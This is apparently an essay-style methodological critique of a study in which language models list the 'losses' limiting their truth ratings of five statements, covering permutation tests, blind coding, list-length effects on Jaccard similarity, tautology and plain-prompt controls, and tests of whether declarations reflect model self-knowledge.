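If the format made no difference, the labels "single" and "separate" would be interchangeable for each design. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference between the formats, so researchers call this a sign-flip test. Yang and Wang added the two models' differences for each design and flipped the sign of the sum, so that both models' results flipped together. There was only one failure, so 39 sums were 0 and one was 1. Flipping that one changes the total from +1 to −1, which is just as far from zero, so p = 1.

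Keeping the models together would have mattered more if there had been more failures. Suppose both models had failed on the same six designs with the single verdict and on none with separate verdicts. Flipping both models' differences together for each design gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.03. Flipping the 12 differences separately gives 2/2¹², or 0.0005, but that counts each of the six designs twice.

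The experiment also shows that a large number of items doesn't guarantee a useful test. With forty designs, the p-value could in principle be as low as about two in a trillion. But designs on which the formats gave the same result contribute nothing, and at least six have to differ in the same direction before p can fall below 0.05. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the near-perfect rejection left little room to detect a difference. A test of declared losses would have the same problem if nearly every list contained the same few themes.

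### Coding themes without seeing the statement

A permutation test starts after someone has assigned declarations to themes, so it can't detect bias in those assignments. Suppose two models write "This cannot be verified" for all five of Mason's statements. A coder who knows which statement each answer belongs to might, trying to be helpful, record what the model presumably meant: "unresolvable self-reference" for the paradox, "uncountable quantity" for the stars, "unknown future" for the rain, and so on. The two models now agree perfectly on every statement, and no theme appears under more than one statement. Shuffling whole lists gives p = 1/120, the lowest value possible, even though all the specificity came from the coder. With five such models, p would be about one in 207 million.

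The most serious doubt about Mason's figure is that Mason may have defined each of the ten reference themes to fit only one statement. If so, any shuffle would reduce the agreement, and the data would almost certainly pass even the right permutation test, however similar the models' reasons were.

The obvious precaution is to hide the statement from the coder. Replacing the topic words and using one set of themes throughout would partly hide it. Someone would also have to remove the models' names and shuffle the declarations from all the models and statements together. A second coder would code the same declarations independently, to check that the themes are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way.

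Yang and Wang did something similar to check a program that looked for model replies that accepted an impossible problem despite stating that the limit had been exceeded. GPT-6.1-Sol, a language model from a different company, classified 94 replies that had accepted an impossible problem. It did not see the program's rules or labels, the name of the model that wrote the reply, or the correct limit. Its labels matched the program's for 83 of the replies. Among the 38 that the program classed as stating the violation, 32 matched, one short of the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance. They describe the check as only partly successful. No human coded the replies. A language model may also be a poor coder for declared losses, because it could use the same stock phrases as the models it is judging.

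A related problem is that choosing the themes after reading the answers raises the agreement, because a researcher who looks through 417 declarations will notice the ideas that recur and make themes out of them. The shuffled data should get the same advantage. Zhang and Yao did this with recordings of brain activity. They calculated 156 measures and picked the one that was most consistent between listeners who heard the same music. The best of 156 measures would look consistent even with random data, so they shuffled the music labels 400 times, recalculated all 156 measures each time, and compared their best measure with the best from each shuffle. The p-value was 0.02, though a more conventional correction for multiple comparisons found nothing significant.

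Nobody could develop new themes by hand for each of 10,000 shuffles, so it is more practical to develop the themes on one group of statements and apply them unchanged to another.

Full blinding is probably impossible, since an item like Mistral's "Self-referential paradox resolution" reveals which statement it came from. But a researcher could use such clues in a test that needs no themes, by removing the topic words and asking people to guess which of the five statements each declaration was about. They would be right 20% of the time by chance. Readers should be unable to tell whether "Inability to verify [topic]" is about the stars or the rain, while "one more or less would change the answer" is clearly about the stars. The researcher could then shuffle the statement labels, keeping each statement's declarations together, to see how often the guesses would do as well by chance. Mason has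 published the models' answers, so the main work left would be finding people to do the guessing.

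## How can a wordy model be compared with a terse one?

The lists would differ in length even if nobody's expectations influenced the choice of themes. In Mason's study, Claude and Mistral gave four to six losses per answer, while Llama and DeepSeek gave two or three. The paper doesn't place Qwen in either group. Mason calls this a difference in "depth but not direction", meaning that all the models converged on the same themes and some wrote more.

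If Claude differs from Llama only in listing more themes, nearly everything on Llama's list for a statement should also be on Claude's. If Claude's six themes often leave out Llama's two, the models also differ in which themes they raise. The paper instead reports average Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared themes by all the themes on either list, so each theme that only Claude lists lowers the score.

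### How list length affects overlap

Suppose a terse model lists two themes, and a wordy model lists the same two plus four others. Their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 1/3. Two terse models that each list two themes and share only one also score 1/3. The score therefore can't distinguish a short list fully contained in a longer one from two lists that substantially disagree. It can never exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one.

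Longer lists of themes also overlap more by chance. If two models choose a and b themes at random from N, they share ab/N on average. The table shows the results for ten possible themes.

| Themes on the two lists | Shared by chance | Jaccard by chance | Highest possible Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 6 and 6 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 1 |

Two random lists of six would score almost as high as Mason's average of 0.450. Most of Mason's lists had fewer than six items, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole average, but the average is hard to interpret without the list lengths.

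Mason's figure of 0.450 also seems too low for "depth but not direction". If Claude and Mistral named the same five themes for each statement, and the other three models all named the same two of those five, the average similarity across the ten pairs of models would be 0.64. If the other three all named the same three, it would be 0.76. Both values are well above 0.450, so the models probably differed in more than how much they wrote. This is a rough comparison, because several losses can belong to one theme and the paper doesn't give the number of themes on each list.

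### Pooled and truncated answers

Pooling a model's repeated answers makes its list of themes longer still. If a model mentions a theme in 30% of its answers, the chance that it does so at least once in five answers is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Suppose there are ten themes, and two models each have a 30% chance of mentioning any given theme in an answer, independently of each other. The average similarity between their answers would be 0.18 for single answers and 0.71 for pools of five. With five such models, about four of the ten themes would appear in every model's pooled answers by chance.

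Mason found eight themes in all five models' answers but doesn't say how many of a model's repeated answers had to include a theme for it to count. One solution is to compare single answers and average the results. Another is to count a theme only if it appears in at least three of a model's five answers. A theme with a 30% chance of appearing in any one answer would meet that threshold 16% of the time. This rule would also discard apt remarks that a model makes only occasionally.

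An output limit can bias the sample in the other direction. Mason first capped every answer at 500 tokens, and 18 of Mistral's 25 answers broke off before the end of the JSON. Software can't read an unfinished JSON object, so Mason lost those whole answers, not just their last items. The seven complete answers were presumably among the shortest. Keeping only those would have made Mistral look terser than it is and might have left some statements with no Mistral answers.

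Mason reran Mistral with a limit of 1,500 tokens and got 25 complete answers. The other models kept the lower limit, but this probably did no harm. Mason reports no truncated lists from them, and the limit only cuts off output, so raising it wouldn't change an answer that had already finished.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) recommends reporting the token limit and the share of truncated answers for each dataset, because an overall figure can hide where the limit matters. It helps to report both for each model too, for the same reason. In Mason's first run, the limit spoiled 14% of all answers but 72% of Mistral's.

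The first run may have affected the published totals. Mason counts 417 declarations in 125 answers, or 3.3 per answer, but a table in the same paper gives 3.0. Another table gives averages of 4.2 to 5.2 losses per answer for the five statements. That table must cover Mistral alone, since 125 answers at that rate would contain about 615 losses, not 417. Mistral's 25 answers then account for 123 of the 417 declarations, and the other four models average 2.9 per answer.

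If the figure of 3.0 came from the first run, with Mistral's 18 broken answers left out, the remaining seven would need to average only about four losses each for the numbers to fit. But the table lists a sample of 125 answers, so this is a guess that the published data could confirm or refute.

### Corrections and their costs

The table applies four measures to a terse list of two themes and a wordy list of six, with ten possible themes.

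| Measure | Terse list inside the wordy one | Unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1 | 0.6 |
| Jaccard after cutting the wordy list to two random themes | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Jaccard with the wordy list's first two themes | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.14 |

The overlap coefficient is the number of shared themes divided by the length of the shorter list. It measures containment, so it suits Mason's claim best, but it inflates wordy models' scores. A model that named all ten themes would score 1 against every other model. Six themes picked at random would include both of a terse model's themes a third of the time. Containment for one statement is therefore weak evidence, but containment for all five would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

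Cutting the longer list to a random sample, and averaging over many samples, removes its advantage from length. But it also tends to remove the themes that the terse model chose, so the score is only 0.24 even when the longer list contains every theme in the shorter one.

Keeping the first few items works better if models put their main points first. Mistral's example list for the stars does this, but its list for the paradox has severities of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, so keeping two items would drop one of the two most serious. The cutoff also depends on which models are in the study. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares summaries from people and models, truncates them all to the length of the shortest and calls this a crude control. It notes that adding a new source means recalculating the scores for all the others. Here, adding a model that declares only one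 loss would mean cutting every list to one item.

A prompt could instead ask every model for exactly three losses. But a terse model might then invent one to reach three, as models did to fill Usman's required fields, and a wordy model would have to leave out some of its points.

Shuffling whole lists between statements keeps each model's list lengths, so it gives a fair baseline for chance agreement. It doesn't raise the ceiling that unequal list lengths put on Jaccard similarity, so the best test of "depth but not direction" would probably combine shuffling with the overlap coefficient. Ecologists have a related problem when they compare which species live where. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides a test of whether two such records are related, but that test would also count shared boilerplate as a relationship.

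Using embeddings doesn't avoid the problem of length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative Reddit users' comments had become more alike after late 2022. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the change Liu had reported.

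They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, removing any connection to the original topic, author or date. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they compared only comments in the same length band, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect of length also depended on the embedding model, and with one of the three they tried, similarity hardly changed with length. A study of declared losses could use the same placebo by swapping each list for one of similar length about another statement.

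Length may also make wordy models look more consistent with themselves. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared the research hypotheses that 12 models proposed in response to two sets of papers. For novel hypotheses, a model's average output length correlated strongly with the similarity between its own answers (0.74 and 0.68), but less with its similarity to other models (0.32 and 0.27). This is another reason to use the specificity measure, which compares only answers from different models.

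### Does Claude detect more ethical contradictions?

A wordy model can also look more perceptive. In their 2026 book, Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez gave four models 12 ethical dilemmas, three times each. The models rated each dilemma on 14 attributes, such as safety, privacy and human autonomy, and reported which attributes contradicted one another.

| Model | Contradictions per case |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6 |
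| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 |

The book concludes that Claude "detects 3.1 times as many contradictions per case as Llama" and treats this as a difference in capability. But it doesn't compare the lists with an answer key, so it hasn't shown that the contradictions are real. A program that picked 6.6 pairs of attributes per case at random would also list 3.1 times as many as Llama. If human judges accepted all of Llama's contradictions but only a third of Claude's, the two models would have about the same number of accepted contradictions.

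The most common contradictions also look suspiciously general. Autonomy against safety appeared in 86 of the 143 usable answers, and privacy against transparency in 85. Of the 91 possible pairs, these two make up roughly 30% of all the contradictions reported. They may well be relevant to many of the dilemmas, but a model working from a stock list of ethical tensions would also write them.

List length and the popularity of certain pairs both affect the measured agreement between Claude and Llama. If both models chose pairs at random, lists averaging 6.6 and 2.1 pairs would share only 0.15 pairs on average. But if each model named each of the two popular pairs 60% of the time, whatever the dilemma, they would share about 0.7 pairs from those two alone. Shuffling whole lists between dilemmas would give a baseline that accounts for both length and popularity. The overlap coefficient would then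 show whether Claude's lists contain Llama's pairs more often than this baseline predicts.

To test capability, researchers could take the two strongest contradictions from each answer, remove the models' names and ask people who have read the dilemma whether each contradiction is real. A separate check of the full lists would show whether Claude's additional contradictions are apt. Ideally, both checks would include only complete answers. The book gives output limits of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens but doesn't report each model's limit or whether any answers reached it.

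The models' recommendations are some evidence against measuring ability by the number of contradictions a model lists. Gemini listed more than GPT-4o but recommended blocking the action in all 35 of its usable answers. GPT-4o distinguished more between cases, recommending human review in 30, blocking in five and permission in one.

### Is a long answer a sign of doubt?

Length could be a sign of uncertainty, as well as a nuisance to correct for. People often ramble when they aren't sure of an answer, and models might do the same.

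Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found some evidence of this in 14 models. They asked questions with answers of a few words at most and told the models to be as concise as possible. The share of answers longer than three tokens ranged from 14% for a Llama 3 model to 74% for a small Mistral model. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model wrote, "It is very large". On all five datasets, the wordy answers had higher uncertainty than the short ones. The researchers measured uncertainty from the models' token probabilities or from the variation between repeated answers.

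Researchers later turned to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the length of this working predicted errors about as well as the model's stated confidence. They found no such signal in the models before reasoning training, and concluded that the training had created it.

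Althoubi disputes that conclusion, using 74,944 answers from eight models. The study scores each signal by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, including for models with no reasoning training, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to the format, since answer length varies much more when a model has to solve a hard problem in full.

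For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the number of hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" scored 0.807 on a set of mathematics problems. After Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, the score fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The count had seemed informative mainly because long answers contained more hedges.

That result doesn't prove that the hedges were uninformative. If "wait" starts another round of checking, hedging makes the answer longer, and correcting for length removes some of the signal. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also found that wrong answers contained more hedges per thousand characters in one reasoning task, even with length held constant (p = 0.0007). In a second task, the difference was in the same direction but could not be distinguished from chance.

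Length is an even weaker guide to correctness in some practical settings. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models answered directly, the median length was 280 tokens for correct answers and 256 for wrong ones, the opposite of what the rambling theory predicts. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 for correct answers and 668 for wrong ones. Both differences were negligible compared with the variation among answers.

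Comparing the lengths of different models' answers is riskier still. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median working was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones on four benchmarks. But the lengths for wrong and correct answers overlapped considerably, and each model had its own typical length. Claude's longer lists therefore don't show that it was more uncertain than Llama. A list that was unusually long for the model that wrote it would be more informative.

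Mistral's lists were longest for John's height and the rain, at 5.2 losses per answer, and shortest for the paradox, at 4.2. Yet average severity was highest for the paradox (0.795) and by far the lowest for John's height (0.510). For these statements at least, the number of losses Mistral listed was a poor guide to how serious it rated them.

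## Do the declarations change when the statement or the instructions change?

When a statement is beyond doubt, the number of limitations a model declares can also be out of step with their severity. Mason's tautology test is based on the idea that a model reporting serious obstacles to judging "2+2=4" would presumably report them for any statement.

### Three statements that can't be false

The tautologies were "2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining". Claude, DeepSeek and Llama each responded to every tautology three times, giving 27 answers. The prompt was the same as in the main experiment, including the requirement for at least one loss.

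| Average per answer | Original five statements | Tautologies |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminacy | 0.739 | 0.031 |
| Highest severity on the list | 0.740 | 0.101 |
| Number of losses | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Indeterminacy fell to about 1/24 of its earlier average, and the highest severity fell to about 1/7. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of compliance, in which a model fills in the form the same way every time.

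The lists of losses shrank much less. The prompt required one loss per answer, and the average number of additional losses fell from 2.0 to 1.0. DeepSeek declared only the required loss each time, at minimal severity, which is as close to "nothing to declare" as the format allowed. Claude and Llama must therefore have averaged 1.5 additional losses per answer. Claude also never gave a tautology a full score for truth, and it rated the indeterminacy of "2+2=4" at 0.05.

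Mason describes the losses for tautologies as minor hedges, such as "language ambiguity" and "formal system assumptions". These would fit almost any statement, and a reader can tell only from their low severity that they can be ignored. Software that displayed the descriptions without the severities would typically show two caveats about a tautology.

The comparison has an obvious flaw, because the first column averages five models and the second only three. This can't explain the fall in the ratings. Even if the two missing models, Mistral and Qwen, had given an indeterminacy of 1 in every answer, the other three would have averaged

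(5 × 0.739 − 2 × 1) / 3 = 0.565

which is still far above 0.031. The same calculation for severity gives 0.567. The flaw matters more for the number of losses. Claude listed four to six for the original statements, and DeepSeek and Llama two or three, so these three models averaged somewhere between 2.7 and 4.0. Their lists may have shrunk by a quarter or by half.

The control also tests only how much doubt a model declares, not whether its reasons fit the statement. A model could easily pass by giving the same stock list of limitations every time and labelling it "severe" for uncertain statements and "trivial" for certain ones. The certain statements are also easy to recognise, since the one about bachelors is a standard textbook example of a statement that is true by definition.

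Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez later gave the same three tautologies to six models, five times each. In all 90 answers, the scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity added to no more than 1. They call this a clean refutation of the idea that the prompt's format produces hyper-truth, but it refutes only the claim that the format pushes every total above 1. The format could still inflate totals for uncertain statements, which have several defensible ratings, whereas the only sensible rating for "2+2=4" is (1, 0, 0). They used the ratings prompt, which doesn't ask for losses, so their result has no bearing on whether the lists are boilerplate.

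### A plain request for limitations

Mason's other new experiment kept the five original statements and changed the instructions. Mason asked the models to identify "any limitations, uncertainties, or difficulties" in determining whether the statement was true or false. The new prompt had no ratings, severities or required losses. The same three models responded to each statement three times, for 45 answers.

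Mason looked for the ten reference themes from the original lists, such as self-reference, temporal uncertainty and moral pluralism, and found all ten in every repetition from every model. Mason concludes that the original prompt is "a *channel*, not a *source*", and that the models' assessment existed before the format that expressed it.

The result shows that the models didn't need the vocabulary of neutrosophic logic, or an instruction to declare something, to produce these themes. But the new prompt still asks for limitations, using three near-synonyms, so a model that fills in templates whenever someone asks for limitations would do the same here.

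The perfect score is also a little suspicious. Ten themes, three models and three repetitions make 90 chances to miss one. If each theme had a 95% chance of appearing, all 90 would appear only about 1% of the time. Perhaps Mason coded the answers generously, or free prose gave the models more room to mention everything. The themes may also have been nearly unavoidable. For example, it's hard to discuss whether it will rain tomorrow without mentioning the future. If any relevant answer would contain a theme, finding it is weak evidence of careful assessment.

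Nobody appears to have tested Mason's statements without asking the model for limitations, though studies of other tasks suggest that the request matters. A researcher could ask whether the number of stars is even, or give the model a task that depends on the answer, and see which doubts the model raises.

### How a request for faults changes what models report

A correct program is like a tautology in that a code reviewer should find no fault in it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked for only a yes or no, while a fuller one told the model to explain any failure and then fix the code. The share of correct programs that the models rejected was an average of 18.8 percentage points higher with the fuller prompt.

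That average comes from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller increase of 5.4 points. Even that increase was partly due to bad labels, since some programs labeled correct had real defects. After further checks, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

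Asking these models to explain and fix faults added about two false alarms per hundred correct programs. The effect was modest, but the models were free to answer that the program was fine. Mason's prompt didn't include that option, so it could easily have a larger effect on the lists.

Farrag's relabelling is also a reason to be careful with tautologies. A limitation that a model lists for "It is raining or it is not raining" may be valid, because drizzle is a borderline case and some logicians reject the general principle that either a statement or its negation must be true. Mason gives a similar explanation for why this statement got slightly higher indeterminacy than the arithmetic.

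Leaving out the request can cause the opposite problem, because models may then fail to mention faults they would otherwise point out. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone but only 10% inside tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, correcting 99% alone and 80% inside tasks.

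The tasks included an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments, so some of this silence came from following that instruction. The researchers also used up to ten task wordings per claim and appear to have counted a claim as uncorrected if the model complied with any of them. That would make the failure rate higher than for a single request.

They conclude that the models knew the claims were false but didn't act on it. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3.5-9B's perplexity on the false claims correlated at 0.96 between the two settings. But a claim's perplexity would probably be similar in both settings even if the claim were true, because the wording is the same. Without true claims for comparison, the correlation is weak evidence that the model recognised an error.

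If models raised Mason's themes without being asked, that would be strong evidence that the themes don't depend on the request, but their failure to do so wouldn't show that the declared losses were invented. A more useful measure is how much more often models add caveats to uncertain statements than to certain ones under each prompt. Suppose a model adds a caveat to 40% of uncertain statements and 5% of certain ones without a request, and to 100% and 95% with one. The gap falls from 35 percentage points to 5, so most of the extra caveats are boilerplate. Under Mason's original prompt, the gap was zero because every answer had to contain a loss.

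### The themes that Mason set aside

The answers to the plain request also included six themes that Mason had not found in the original lists. The most common was the ambiguity of language, which appeared in 42% of the answers. Another 22% mentioned pragmatic truth. The others were observer dependence, incompleteness, the choice of logical framework, and change over time.

Mason calls these preconditions and excludes them. On this view, one has to settle what "rain" and "tomorrow" mean before judging whether it will rain tomorrow, but after that the ambiguity no longer matters. Mason therefore takes the absence of these themes from the original lists as a sign that the formal prompt worked, because it kept the models to doubts that affect the ratings.

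The distinction between relevant doubts and mere preconditions is hard to apply consistently. The main obstacle to judging whether John is tall is what "tall" means, and Mason counts "contextual definitions" among the ten relevant themes. Doubt about definitions is therefore treated as relevant to the statement about John's height but as a mere precondition for the one about rain.

The themes arguably appeared under the original prompt too. Mason quotes two hedges from the tautology control, which used that prompt, and one of them is "language ambiguity". Mistral's list for the stars mentioned the "mathematical ambiguity" of "even", and its list for the paradox included "Formal system dependency", which sounds much like the choice of logical framework. Whether such items count as new themes depends on how someone codes them.

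The exclusion matters because language ambiguity could make the lists for different statements look alike. It is the study's best candidate for boilerplate, since it fits nearly any sentence and models listed it even for statements that can't be false.

The mentions of ambiguity may still have been apt. 42% of 45 answers is 19, and any two of the five statements account for 18 answers. If nearly all the mentions were about John's height and the morality of lying, where the words "tall" and "right" really are ambiguous, the models were being selective. If the mentions were spread evenly, appearing in about four of the nine answers to each statement, they would look more like habit. Mason's example of ambiguity about rain suggests that they weren't confined to the obvious cases. The paper gives no breakdown by statement, but Mason has published the answers, so anyone could count.

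### Does severity follow indeterminacy?

For the severity test, Mason calculated the correlation coefficient r across the 125 original answers, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

Some correlation would arise simply because the statements differ. The statement about John's height might get low numbers for both, and the paradox high numbers for both. Mason corrected for this by removing the average for each statement. Mason then removed the average for each model, since some models may use higher numbers throughout.

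| Averages removed | Highest severity and indeterminacy | Average severity and indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Statement | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Statement and model | 0.29 | Not reported |

The square of r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For the highest severity, this share falls from 61% to 8% after both corrections. Mason reports that the link with average severity disappeared almost entirely. One possible explanation is that a model gives its main reason a severity that matches its indeterminacy score, and gives the other items on the list fairly arbitrary numbers.

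Mason argues that this coherence was "unprompted", because the ratings and losses were independent fields and nothing told the models to match them. But the prompt in the paper's appendix tells the models to declare "why your indeterminacy value is what it is", and defines severity as how much a loss affects the evaluation. A model explaining an indeterminacy of 0.9 that it has just given would naturally list a serious obstacle, so following the instructions well should produce the correlation.

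The order of the fields could also link the severity of the losses to the indeterminacy score. The prompt put the three scores before the losses, and a model writes its answer in order, so it may have fitted each severity to the indeterminacy score it had already written. Asking for the losses first, or in a separate conversation, would help show whether the two agree for a reason other than field order.

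The remaining correlation of 0.29 is less secure than its p-value of below 0.001 suggests. Mason calls it a relationship within cells, where a cell is one model's answers to one statement, but removing the averages for statements and models still leaves differences between cells. For example, when asked for ratings alone, DeepSeek gave the paradox an indeterminacy of 0.5 every time, while Claude and Llama gave it 1. If DeepSeek also did this in the main experiment and chose moderate severities to match, one unusual opinion would count five times. At the extreme, if every model repeated itself exactly, there would be 25 separate answers instead of 125, and a correlation of 0.29 would have a p-value of about 0.16. Removing each cell's average would show whether the two numbers rise and fall together between repetitions.

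Mason also argues that having to list losses makes the ratings more consistent. For the stars, the variance of the indeterminacy score was 0.0029 with the list and 38 times as high, 0.1112, without it. But the second figure pools three different prompts. One forced the scores to add up to 1, and another derived indeterminacy from the model's probabilities of yes and no. If one prompt always produced a score of 1 and another always 0.4, an equal mixture would have a variance of 0.09 even though the score never varied within either prompt. The fair comparison is with the plain ratings prompt alone.

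### Hedges that came from the grammar of the prompt

Mason removed several features of the original prompt at once. A more controlled approach is to keep the wording fixed and change only the fact that should matter. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues did this in their study of Qwen3.5-4B, which found that the phrase "the answer to whether" made the model more likely to write "depends". Their first round of results made the wrong interpretation look convincing.

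A language model processes text in stages called layers, and its intermediate work after each layer is a long list of numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates those numbers into words. For each layer, they estimated how small changes in the numbers affect what the model writes, immediately or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. They describe the lens as approximate, and its basic form covers only words that are single tokens.

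Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues used the lens to add up the probabilities of their supporting, refuting and hedging words. They left out "yes", "no" and "not", which were common after every kind of prompt.

The first round used three kinds of prompts, twenty of each. In the conflict prompts, an authoritative source stated a fact and a weaker source denied it, and the text broke off at "Therefore, the claim that … is". The belief prompts presented a common myth as the user's belief. The factual prompts were requests for simple facts, such as the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

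| Result from the first round | First interpretation | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuting words were about 2,000 to 50,000 times as probable after conflict prompts as after factual ones | The model registers the conflict | Same wording, but the weaker source agrees | They were still about 250 to 3,000 times as probable |
| Hedging words were more probable than refuting ones for all 20 myths | The model remains unsure about the myths | Same wording, with true beliefs | No detectable difference in hedging |
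| Refuting words became about 250 times less probable towards the last layer | The model suppresses its verdict | Let the model continue writing | It stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

The factual prompts were a poor baseline because they differed from the others in grammar as well as in content. "The claim that … is" can end in "true" or "false", so it raises the probability of both words, while a sentence about a currency calls for the currency's name. The verdict that seemed to fade appeared in the text almost immediately, so it had not been suppressed.

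With only twenty prompts of each kind, the test could have missed a modest difference in how much the model hedged about true and false beliefs. But the original effect was very large, and the like-for-like comparison showed no sign of it.

The measure that survived compares refuting words with supporting ones:

B = log₁₀(F) − log₁₀(T)

F and T are the total probabilities of the two groups. If a phrase makes both groups 1,000 times as probable, both logarithms rise by 3 and B stays the same. This is why B resists the effect of grammar that made the other measures unusable.

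B was positive in every layer analysed when the sources conflicted, meaning that refuting words were more probable than supporting ones, and negative when the sources agreed. The gap was widest in the middle layers, at about 3, which corresponds to a thousandfold change in the ratio of refuting to supporting words. B was higher for the conflicting version of an item than for the agreeing version in 19 of the 20 pairs.

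The paper's title describes this as internal verdicts tracking evidence, but a simpler process could produce it. The controlled prompts differed in whether the second source denied or confirmed the claim, so the model might only have linked the denial's negative tone to the word "false". It often went on to call a true claim false because the last source had denied it, even though the more authoritative source had affirmed it. Reversing the order of the sources, or having the more authoritative one make the denial, would help show whether the model weighs evidence or follows the most recent sentence.

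The belief prompts are better evidence of knowledge because the user endorsed every claim in the same words. The ratio of refuting to supporting words was still 4 to 10 times as high for myths as for true beliefs, a difference that looking only at the model's hedging would have missed. This may be partly because people often write "myth" near famous myths, but that association is itself a kind of knowledge about them.

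These results come from one small model and a few sentence patterns. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues also read the lens at only one position in each prompt, and they didn't alter the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed.

The same kind of control would work better than tautologies for testing declared losses. Each statement in the table below follows the pattern of one of Mason's but leaves little room for doubt. The pairs are invented.

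| Mason's statement | Matched statement | Caveat that would suggest a template |
|---|---|---|
| The number of stars in the universe is even. | The number of planets in the Solar System is even. | The exact number is unobservable. |
| John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall. | John is 2.20 meters tall, therefore John is tall. | "Tall" depends on the context. |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow. | It rained in New York last year. | There is no access to weather data. |
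| This sentence is false. | This sentence is in English. | Self-reference prevents a stable truth value. |

The prompt should let the model return an empty list if it has nothing to declare. When the statement is about the eight planets instead of stars, a model that adapts its caveats should drop the one about counting, while a model that fills in a template would keep it and change "stars" to "planets".

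## Do specific declarations describe the model or only the statement?

If a model stopped mentioning the difficulty of counting when a statement about stars was changed to one about planets, it would be adapting its caveats to the statement. Those caveats might still not describe the model, because a caveat can fit a statement and be equally true of everyone who reads that statement.

Mason's statements do little to test self-knowledge because, as with the stars, the obstacle to judging them usually lies outside the model. The obstacle is logic for the paradox, the word "tall" for John's height and moral disagreement for the lie, and a model can describe each of these correctly without any information about itself. Only the rain statement allows a real difference between models, since one with a search tool could look up a forecast. Mason's prompts mention no tools, so "no access to weather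 data" was presumably true of all five models. Because models can share a limit like this, their agreement doesn't rule out self-report, although it does count against it wherever their knowledge differs.

Mason nevertheless concludes that "the model has the distinction" between a paradox and an unknown fact. This could mean that the model has learned that they are different problems, knowledge about logic and astronomy that a textbook also contains. It could also mean that the model is in two different states of uncertainty when it reads the two statements. The lists are decent evidence that the model has this knowledge, but not that it is in different states.

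Mason acknowledges as a limitation that models may write plausible declarations with no internal distinction behind them. Mason replies that the declarations were specific to each domain and consistent across repetitions, but a well-learned comment on the statement would be too. Mason also suggests checking the declarations against the models' token probabilities. That check might be inconclusive, because a model could give "true" and "false" a probability of 50% each for both statements, and the difference would then be missing from the probabilities, as it was from the ratings.

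### A test that could tell them apart

A better test uses questions with known answers that some models get right and others get wrong. If a model's declarations describe the model, they should predict its own errors better than another model's declarations do.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, and A declares doubt about 30 of them.

| Result | Questions | Questions that A doubts |
|---|---|---|
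| Both right | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Only A right | 10 | 5 |
| Only B right | 10 | 5 |

A marks 30 of the 100 questions as uncertain. It is wrong on 25 of those 30 (83%) and on only 5 of the other 70 (7%). This gap reflects questions that are hard for both models rather than A's self-knowledge, since B is also wrong on 25 of the same 30. On the 20 questions that only one model got right, A marks half of its errors and half of its correct answers as uncertain, so its declarations give no information about what A in particular knows. If A had self-knowledge, it might mark eight of the ten questions that only B got right and two of the ten that only A got right.

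Some models are also better than others at judging any answer, whoever wrote it. Comparing every combination removes this effect:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A→A + B→B) − (A→B + B→A)]

A→B measures how well A's declarations predict B's errors. If A is simply the better judge, A→A and A→B rise together and cancel out. If B's errors are easy to predict, A→B and B→B also rise together and cancel out.

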